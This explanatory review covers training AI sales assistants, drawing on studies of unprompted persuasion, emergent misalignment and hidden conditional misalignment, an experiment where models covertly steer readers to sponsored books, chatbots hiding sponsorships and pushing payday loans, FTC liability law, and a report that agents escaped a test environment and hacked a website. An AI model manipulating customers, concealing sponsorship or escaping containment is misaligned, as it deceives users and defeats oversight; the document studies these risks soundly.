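Chang and colleagues report no significance tests. If the six categories are equal in size, each percentage point is one claim. The increase for conspiracy theories would then be much too large to be chance, but the rise from 25% to 33% could easily be chance. The 4% for harmful acts would be four replies, and if both models were equally likely to write such replies, all four would come from the trained model one time in 16.

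The model may have become more argumentative on controversial issues than the flat result in the table suggests, because the judge counted arguments for the listed claim but not arguments against it, however forceful.

The published replies show the change more clearly. When one user said they saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the untrained model called this a thoughtful perspective and mentioned the merits of both. The trained model wrote, as an advertisement might, that the taste of fresh juice "is simply unparalleled." When another user condemned kidnapping and torture, the trained model replied that such measures may sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

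The simplest explanation is that the model learned to answer an opinion with a one-sided argument and kept doing so when the subject changed. The replies in its training examples supported the user's claim, but in the test the model often contradicted the user, so it wasn't merely copying the pattern of those examples.

### Changing activations instead of weights

Chang and colleagues also tried to produce unprompted persuasion without training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model is writing, and leaves the weights alone:

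$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Chang and colleagues extracted patterns for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters, and built one for persuasion from 36 pairs of examples from the benchmark itself.

Steering had little effect on persuasion, although the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating models displayed the intended traits. With steering at a single layer, the clearest increase was for conspiracy theories under the hallucinating pattern, from 24% to 28%, and most other categories fell slightly. Steering every layer raised some categories a little and lowered others. No steered model argued for a plainly harmful act. The persuasion pattern did no better than the others, although it started with an advantage.

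Fine-tuning on the replies of an evil character, by contrast, raised attempts from 0% to 82% for harmful acts and from 23% to 70% for conspiracy theories. Training on harmless arguments produced an increase about three-quarters as large for conspiracy theories, but almost no increase for harmful acts. The harmless training seems to have taught a habit of arguing more than a general tendency to behave badly.

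### Trying to persuade and succeeding

All these figures count attempts to persuade, meaning cases where the model pushes a position or uses rhetorical techniques to influence the user. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether these attempts succeeded in changing users' beliefs or actions. A model that argues more often could persuade fewer people if the arguing annoys them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how well it persuaded people. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear,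 when its prompt asked for such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The model persuaded people better than the cards did under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two.

The health experiment was more like a sale, because participants could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement that Akbulut and colleagues had invented. Prompting the model to manipulate made people more likely to switch their preference between two supplements, but neither version of the model significantly changed how many paid for the trial. So a rise in attempts, such as the one Chang and colleagues found, doesn't show how many more people would change their minds or buy something.

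Attempts to persuade can still matter to a shop. A customer who wants her parcel doesn't want to debate magnesium, and she may not know that the assistant has no basis for its advice. Larkfield would also need to compare any trained assistant with an ordinary one, because general models already use persuasion unasked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations that didn't call for persuasion and still found persuasive techniques, with more appeals to emotion when the subject was mental health.

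### Emergent misalignment

Chang and colleagues built on the finding that training on a narrow task can change a model's general behavior. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, named it emergent misalignment, and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. El and Zou use the same term in their subtitle, but they measured misrepresentation within the sales task they trained their models on.

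The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was about 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on flawed code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of bad examples from that of fine-tuning itself. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one of their two runs.

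A small model is not necessarily safe, however. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite earlier work that produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The training data seems to matter at least as much as size. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used the same base model as Chang and colleagues. The model scored 21.1 on a deception test before training, 27.8 after training on badly flawed code and 20.0 after training on badly wrong mathematics. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave no misaligned answers before the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial advice. Afterwards, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. This is worrying for anyone who trains a model to sell investments, though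 the training data was deliberately bad.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often misbehaved in different ways, so a single rate can hide large differences. The benchmark does not score unprompted persuasion, so a model could do well on it and still argue with customers.

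### What the remedies cost

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps and found that broad misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned its task. The last copy saved before this happened kept 93% of the task performance on average, and 75% in the worst case. A deployer would have to test each saved copy on unrelated subjects, though, and Chang and colleagues report results only for the end of training. Early stopping may also work less well for persuasion, because the unwanted behavior is the trained behavior itself, applied to the wrong subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein found the side effect harder to separate from the task when the two were similar, as with medical training and general untruthfulness.

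Kaczér and colleagues compared remedies that a company hosting fine-tuning could apply during training. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Meta used for AdLlama, reduced broad misalignment but got in the way of learning a task that differed greatly from the model's usual behaviour. Mixing in random examples of good conduct left the model free to learn but made its answers less coherent. The best results came from choosing those examples $d$ by a score:

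$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{bad}}(d) - L_{\text{good}}(d)}{L_{\text{good}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{good}}$ measures how improbable the example's answer is under a well-behaved model, and $\bar{L}_{\text{bad}}$ is the average for several models that the researchers deliberately misaligned. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps a few very predictable answers from dominating. If the values are 1.0 and 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A misaligned model would be unlikely to write the high-scoring examples. Kaczér and colleagues also had to filter out refusals, which scored well but made the trained model's answers less coherent. The host needs a set of misaligned models to calculate the scores, but it could reuse them for many customers.

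The trade-off is steeper when models are rewarded for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* subtracted 0.3 from a model's reward for each improper technique it used, such as false information or a threat. This penalty cut the use of such techniques by more than half, and it reduced coercion more than falsehoods. The models' influence on simulated jurors rose by about 27% with the penalty, compared with at least 75% without it. The runs with and without the penalty used different prompts, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the penalty reduced persuasiveness.

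Some remedies for misalignment hide it instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, they trained models on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled a coding task.

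A company that adds good examples to its sales data, as AISO Boost did to teach Javo limits, might still end up with a model that passes a general safety test but behaves differently when a conversation looks like a sale. A test that includes prompts that resemble sales conversations would be more likely to catch this.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour. Developers want the model to associate the behaviour with that instruction, which they then remove. But similar instructions, and even opposite ones, could bring the behaviour back.

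Remedies applied before the deployer receives the model have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that an earlier intervention reduced misalignment on unrelated subjects from 41% to 17% after training on risky advice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose original training data emphasised well-behaved AI were still susceptible to this kind of misalignment.

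### The missing test on sales data

Chang and colleagues used one small model, one dataset and one random seed, so another run might give different figures. The users were simulated, and no human checked the judge's decisions. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. A copy trained on the same claims with balanced replies would have shown how much of the change came from the persuasive arguments rather than from fine-tuning in general.

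Real sales data could produce more or less spillover. Javo's supervised training used about 1,600 times as many examples as this experiment, which might strengthen the model's tendency to persuade. But sales conversations also include delivery questions and customers who only want information, so they might teach a model when not to persuade.

A better test would train two copies of a model on the same real customer messages. One would learn successful salespeople's replies, with any false claims removed, and the other would learn plain, accurate answers. Researchers would repeat this with several base models and random seeds, then have both copies talk about health, politics and personal decisions with no instruction to persuade. Half of those conversations would contain cues from a shop, such as its usual greeting. Human raters who didn't know which copy wrote each reply would count arguments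 for or against a position, and a further experiment would measure whether real people changed their minds.

Such a test would need about 1,200 independent conversations per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 23% to 28%. The spillover would be general if the sales-trained copies argued more in every setting. If they argued more only after a shop's greeting, a retailer could not rely on ordinary safety tests to detect it. A difference close to zero, with a narrow interval, would be good evidence that the result from Chang and colleagues doesn't carry over to selling.

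Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training a model on harmless persuasion changes its behavior on other topics. Tannenbaum reports no test of Javo outside sales and customer service. The audit in *IB-RL* (2026), which trained an agent for car sales, checks for false statements about the car being sold and for leaked internal text. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models to persuade other models of false facts, then checked that they had kept their general knowledge. It did not check whether the models had started persuading unasked.

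Outside researchers would struggle to get the data. Su and colleagues cannot release all their training dialogues because they come from real customers. Zhang and colleagues started with anonymised sales calls and generated further scenarios from them, so their collection is only partly real. AISO Boost could run much of the test itself because it already has the conversations, the base model, and versions of Javo with and without the limit examples.

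## A shopping assistant told to promote sponsored products

A business can make a model favour certain products just by writing the preference into its prompt, so the effect of a prompt alone is the baseline for judging what fine-tuning adds. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured that effect with 2,012 people choosing a book.

### Choosing a book

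The participants, Americans who regularly read ebooks, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the study. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored, so these were on average no better than the others. Each chat assistant ran on one of five general models, also chosen at random: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

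One group of participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. A second group used a chat assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue description under each. In the third group, the persuasion condition, the assistant wrote the descriptions itself and was told to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never mention that it was sponsored. A fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them. For the fifth group, the assistant was told to persuade people without their noticing.

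| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, placement only | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

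Random choice would give 20%, so placement had little effect. Instructing the models to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over placement in the same chat window, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3% of the people in the persuasion condition reported any bias, and they could usually name the right book.

The prompt was forceful. It told the models not to be afraid to be explicit, and the two undisclosed versions added that participants had consented to being deceived. A shop could not honestly tell its assistant that, and some models might refuse to hide a sponsorship without it. The labelled version still reached 55.5% without this line, so the line probably contributed little to the persuasion.

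The participants also had little at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that persuaded participants really wanted what they had chosen. But most people in every condition preferred the dollar, even though books in the catalogue averaged $7.40. They probably didn't care much which book they got, which would have made them easier to steer.

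Participants could change their minds after learning which books were sponsored. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, which was roughly one in seven or eight of those who had kept it. On the search page, it fell by only 1.2 points.

### Did the label help?

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and more than half of those warned still chose one. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels could have a useful effect that this experiment was too small to detect. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one and gave its assistant a somewhat different prompt, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

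The detection score of 35.1% comes from a survey question about whether the assistant was biased, so some of the other two-thirds may have noticed the labels. A person could see the word "Sponsored" without concluding that the sponsorship explained the assistant's enthusiasm, and the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. A label also identifies only the promoted book, so it doesn't show that the assistant has played down the other four.

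### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

Salvi and colleagues had three models check every description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. These labels closely matched those of human coders. For each tactic, the researchers then subtracted its frequency in descriptions of ordinary books from its frequency in descriptions of sponsored ones. These are the differences in the persuasion condition:

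| Tactic | Sponsored minus other books, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | +96 |
| Links to the reader's own tastes | +65 |
| Plausible claims that the catalogue can't confirm | +43 |
| Popularity as a reason to read | +33 |
| Claims that the catalogue contradicts | +3 |
| Flat, perfunctory description | −42 |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 |

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, and their language was less analytical. This differs from the political experiments, where models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims.

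When the assistant concealed the promotion, it described sponsored and other books more evenly. The gap in links to the reader's tastes fell to 33 points, and the gap in flat descriptions fell to 8. Part of this change follows directly from the prompt, which told the models to keep the descriptions similar in length. Sponsored descriptions were still 29 words longer, and caveats were still 38 points more common for the other books.

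To see which tactics went with successful persuasion, the researchers fitted the equation

$$Y_i = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{11}\beta_k\,\Delta_{k,i} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ chose a sponsored book and 0 otherwise, $\Delta_{k,i}$ measures how unevenly the assistant used tactic $k$ in the sponsored book's favour, $\gamma_i$ adjusts for the condition and the model, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_k$ was 0.209 for caveats. If an assistant attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book, the predicted chance of choosing a sponsored book was 20.9 points higher than if it had treated them alike. The figures were 18.9 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 11.8 for links to the reader's tastes.

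Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded readers more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. That is plausible but not firmly established. The models chose their own tactics, so they may have used different language with readers who were already leaning towards the sponsored book. Superlatives appeared in almost every conversation, which left too little variation to estimate their effect. When the researchers added seven more measures of language, such as length and confidence, the coefficients for caveats and flat descriptions shrank and were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

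### Why fact-checking misses most of this

Suppose Larkfield earns more on one of two foam mattresses. Both sleep warm, and customers can return either within 100 nights. The assistant mentions the warmth only when it describes the less profitable mattress, and the return policy only when it describes the more profitable one. Everything the assistant says matches the product sheet, but the customer comes away believing that only one mattress sleeps warm and only the other can be returned.

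A fact-checker that rejects only false claims would have caught the outright fabrications, which were the smallest difference in the books table at 3 points. A stricter one that requires catalogue support for every claim, the rule Javo learned, would also have caught many of the plausible inventions. Neither would reject a true caveat, a dull sentence or a superlative, and neither would catch omissions, because they leave no claim to check.

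A better test compares the descriptions with one another. Larkfield could ask its assistant the same customer questions twice, with a different mattress sponsored each time, and check whether its caveats about each mattress change. Salvi and colleagues did something similar across thousands of descriptions by choosing the sponsored books at random.

Sales figures can't be used to tell whether an assistant is steering customers to poor matches. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents, points out that an A/B test looks the same whether a message steered a traveller to a poor match with a higher commission or helped them find a better trip.

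### When the sponsored product is a worse deal

Choosing a sponsored book cost the participants nothing extra. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with a stronger conflict of interest. A simulated customer asked a travel assistant for a flight, and the model was given two options, of which the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. The model's prompt suggested prioritising the sponsoring airlines but did not require it.

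Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Gemini 3 Pro and the same Claude model were also among the five book assistants, which did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. This is probably because the book assistants were directly ordered to persuade, which leaves much less room for a model's own tendencies than a mild suggestion does. Promoting the sponsored book was also less objectionable, since the book wasn't a bad deal.

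In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models often suggested a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in an average of 65% of these cases and left out the price in 21%. The models had not been told to hide either, so such omissions can occur without training or instructions to conceal information.

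Customers can reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten open-weights models and two from OpenAI. When the customer asked for a table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weights models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. It may help less with books or mattresses, where the assistant still decides which drawbacks to list.

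Maier and colleagues see no comparable remedy for harmful products. When a customer in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials. The researchers counted promotions by searching for names and phrases, which they estimate overcounts by less than 2%.

### How the main chatbots separate ads from answers

OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, using a design that keeps sponsors separate from the model that writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process. Software turns the conversation into a search for matching ads, and a language model further trained for this task selects candidates. An auction then sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.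 By October the programme covered 89 countries.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If this separation works as described, it addresses the problem in the book experiment better than a label could, because a model that has no information about who the sponsor is can't selectively add caveats about the sponsor's competitors. Microsoft also separates paid ads from Copilot's response, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google places ads above or below its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, and in some markets within them.

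Users seem to prefer labelled ads at the end. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare versions of 258 chatbot answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. Adding a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. People tended to like ads least in the positions where they noticed them most easily, so a chatbot company has a financial reason to put ads where users will notice them more. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

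Sponsored Agents, a format that OpenAI was testing in September, is a more important change for selling. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026), a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. ChatGPT's ordinary answer may still be neutral, but after the click the user is talking to a sales agent in the same app. Larkfield's assistant could be that agent.

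### What training could add

To compare prompting and fine-tuning cleanly, researchers would give one copy of a base model a sales prompt, train another copy for sales, and have both sell the same products to similar customers. The closest comparisons don't meet these conditions. Javo outsold GPT-5.2 given a sales prompt, but the two had different base models. In the political experiments, a prompt asking for facts and a trained reward model produced gains of about the same size, but those experiments didn't measure sales.

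Marquardt and Brule (2025) did find, in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, that training beat prompting at producing natural, conversational replies, even with only 100 examples. They work for a company, Restack, and did not test selling. Training can also help a model judge what people will like. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on their participants' choices, and it predicted other choices better than eight much larger models that were only prompted.

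Tests of persuasion outside sales show a similar pattern. Ju and colleagues found that no single prompted strategy worked best everywhere, and that preference optimisation improved results by teaching models to choose among strategies. Cheng and You (2025) report in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. A prompted frontier model may already be persuasive enough for a shop, so the main commercial benefit of training could be similar results from a cheaper model.

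A trained model also needs fewer instructions. If Larkfield's sales prompt is 1,000 tokens long and its assistant writes four replies in each of 1,000 weekly chats, the model processes 4 million tokens of instructions a week. Training could make most of them unnecessary, although this saves less money when providers charge less for repeated text, as they often do.

Training might also make the assistant more consistent, because prompts can misfire. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%, far above its usual rate. A model's behaviour can also change when its provider updates it, as in the political experiments. Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o where the original results implied about 71%, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in between. Downloading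 a model with open weights would protect Larkfield from such updates, whether or not it trained the model.

A shop can change a prompt in minutes when a sponsor leaves, so training a model to favour a particular brand would be wasteful. It would make more sense to train it to favour whichever product the catalogue marks as sponsored. An auditor who read the prompt would then find a product list with a sponsorship field but no instruction to persuade anyone, whereas the purpose was explicit in the book assistants' prompts.

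Larkfield might not know that its assistant had learned to steer customers toward more profitable mattresses. If Larkfield rewarded each sale according to its profit, and caveats about less profitable mattresses raised profits, training would reinforce the caveats without anyone having asked for them. An auditor couldn't test for this by moving a sponsorship field from one product to another, because there would be no such field. The auditor would need the training data and the reward formula, or would have to compare the assistant's descriptions with those of the untuned base model.

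## The Rytr order and American consumer-protection law

In American consumer-protection law, what the customer read matters more than what caused a chatbot to write it. A chatbot that describes a foam mattress as latex misleads the customer equally whether the cause was a prompt, a training run or chance. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Customers can't sue under Section 5, but they can under many state consumer laws.

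The shop that runs the chatbot is the easiest company to hold liable, but it is much less clear when the companies that trained the model are liable too. The FTC has taken opposing positions on a similar question in the case of Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

### Deception

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) lists three things the FTC must show to prove deception. Ferguson was then a commissioner and now chairs the agency.

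1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in some other practice.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers decided.

Suppose Larkfield sells to Americans, and its assistant describes the polyurethane mattress as natural latex. That is a representation by Larkfield, because the assistant answers customers on its behalf. A reasonable shopper would expect a mattress shop to know what its mattresses are made of. The claim is explicit, and the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material (Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*). So the claim meets all three parts of the test.

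None of the test's three elements requires intent. Sayyed describes it as settled law that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception, and the FTC need not show that any particular customer believed the claim. The test concerns the effect on a buyer, and an honest mistake about latex misleads a buyer as much as a lie does. A test that required intent would also favour companies that avoided finding out what their software told customers. Some other laws do require intent. The main federal law against hacking applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, so it is hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks in on its own.

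A notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't protect Larkfield, because fine print does not correct a prominent claim that contradicts it. The correct information further down the product page wouldn't protect Larkfield either, if the FTC applied its rule on misleading headlines.

The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for their factual claims. The invented "silicone" claim in the Stanford simulation would have lacked that basis even if the watch case had turned out to be silicone. Vague praise is safer because it counts as puffery, which ordinary consumers are presumed not to take seriously. Most of the superlatives in the book experiment would probably count as puffery, although they helped make the sponsored book sound better than its rivals.

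The FTC may sue only when doing so is in the public interest, so one wrong answer is unlikely to bring a lawsuit. A lawsuit is more likely if an assistant repeats a false claim to hundreds of customers, and training the assistant on sales could cause that repetition if the claim sells well.

### Unfairness

Unfairness is a separate charge. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

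Suppose 200 customers each pay $150 more for the "latex" mattress than they would have paid for foam. They lose $30,000 in total, and the FTC has long treated small losses to many people as a substantial injury. Few of them could have discovered the truth without cutting the mattress open, though Larkfield would point out that it accepts returns for 100 nights.

In an unfairness case, the benefits the FTC must weigh depend on which practice it challenges. A false claim has no benefits. But if the FTC challenged the use of an assistant that sometimes makes things up, it would have to weigh the errors against the correct answers that thousands of other customers received. For a false claim about a product, deception is the simpler charge, because the FTC doesn't have to prove injury or weigh benefits.

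### The case against Rytr

Rytr's tool had 43 functions for drafting emails, song lyrics, product descriptions and other text. One was called "Testimonial & Review." A subscriber entered a product name or keywords, chose a tone and received up to three draft reviews. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text with any of the functions.

The FTC filed its complaint against Rytr in September 2024. According to the FTC's summary, the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the subscriber had entered, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them unchanged. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) cites the complaint's figures that 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 drafts and 114 had each generated over 1,000.

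The complaint charged that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Under this legal theory, a company can be liable for supplying others with the tools of deception. The complaint also charged that the service itself was unfair. According to the National Law Review, the reasoning was that shoppers could not tell the drafts from real reviews, that the function had little or no legitimate use, and that honest businesses would lose sales to competitors with fake praise.

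The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to bring the case, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating consumer reviews or testimonials.

### Who answers for a tool's output?

Ferguson and Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, each wrote a dissent and joined the other's. Ferguson traces the theory of means and instrumentalities to a 1922 Supreme Court case, in which a manufacturer had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it hadn't deceived anyone, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the truth. The Court held the manufacturer liable because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the theory against suppliers of cards and boards custom-made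 for illegal lotteries.

Ferguson argues that Rytr's tool was different because people could also use it to draft honest reviews. If a possible illegal use were enough to make a supplier liable, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He argues that the supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. In one precedent, a court held a clockmaker liable because it had licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using the name to deceive buyers, and did nothing.

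Holyoak objected that the complaint did not identify any draft that a user had posted. She considered the majority's failure to weigh the tool's benefits a more serious flaw. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had in fact been shedding more. The owner could then correct the draft and post a more useful review.

In December 2025, the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to withdraw the settlement order. President Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review earlier orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts the dissenters' reasoning and concludes that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said it was inconsistent with the law to condemn a tool just because someone might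 misuse it.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the FTC of putting technology companies' profits over people. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the withdrawal of the order as a shift from policing the tool to policing whoever publishes fake reviews. A separate 2024 FTC rule prohibits such reviews, and the agency sent companies a letter stressing that they had to comply.

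The dissenters had the better legal argument about this complaint. Banning a product with honest uses requires evidence that it caused harm or was likely to, and the complaint contained very little. But the subscriber figures deserved more attention than either dissenter gave them. Someone who drafted ten reviews a day would need nearly three years to reach 10,000, so those 24 subscribers were very unlikely to be describing their own purchases. The figures don't show that anyone posted the drafts, but they were a good reason to find out. Evidence of posting, together with proof that Rytr had seen the figures, might have satisfied Ferguson's own test.

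### The company that tuned the model

If Larkfield paid another company to fine-tune its assistant, that company's position would resemble Rytr's, except that the assistant's replies would go straight to customers. Holyoak stresses that Rytr's subscribers chose the tone, decided whether to praise or criticise the product, and could edit or discard a draft. With a sales assistant, nobody can correct a false claim such as "natural latex" before the customer reads it. This makes harm easier to prove, but a sales assistant plainly has lawful uses, so the FTC would still have to show more than a risk of false claims.

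In the order withdrawing the Rytr settlement, the FTC lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception. One is supplying deceptive marketing material that sellers then use. This might cover a company that trained the assistant on a script full of invented test results, but the latex claim was not in any script. Another is supplying an inherently deceptive product, such as a model built specifically to invent discounts.

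The third is supplying a product while knowing, or having reason to know, that the customer will use it to violate Section 5. It is hard to say how much the supplier has to know. AISO Boost knows from its audit that Javo makes an unsupported claim in about 0.15% of its replies. If that were enough, almost every company that sells a chatbot would be liable, because they all know that models make mistakes. Ferguson rejects that kind of result in his dissent. A specific warning is much stronger evidence of knowledge. If Larkfield reported that the assistant kept calling foam latex, and the tuning company left it running, the facts would be closer to those of the clockmaker's case.

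The easiest case against a tuning company would concern its own sales pitch. If it told Larkfield that the assistant never makes things up, it would be directly liable for that claim, and the FTC wouldn't need the means-and-instrumentalities theory. On the same day as his Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported such a case against DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer."

The FTC made similar charges in August 2025 against Air AI, which sold conversational AI for sales and customer service. It accused the company of misleading businesses about whether the product could replace human representatives, how much buyers could earn, and whether they could get refunds. The alleged victims were the businesses that bought the agent, not the people it talked to, so a company that sells AI agents may face more legal risk from its promises to buyers than from what the agents tell the buyers'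 customers.

### The provider of the base model

The provider supplied a general model with many lawful uses and probably doesn't know what Larkfield's mattresses are made of. If Larkfield downloaded open weights, the provider never sees the conversations either. It would be hard to show that such a provider had reason to know about a false claim.

A provider that hosts the tuned model can see more. If its staff read transcripts in which the assistant repeatedly invents materials, they have the knowledge that Ferguson's test requires. The test could give providers a reason not to read transcripts, though "reason to know" limits the benefit of ignoring obvious signs. European law instead puts certain duties directly on companies that modify a model.

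Section 5 still applies to what a provider says about its own model. A provider that advertises its model as unable to invent facts needs evidence for that claim.

### Ferguson on AI agents

In 2026 Ferguson spoke more about what companies owe the public when their AI systems act on their own. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a badly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson objected to language that treats agents like people, because companies could use it to avoid responsibility for results they had caused. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

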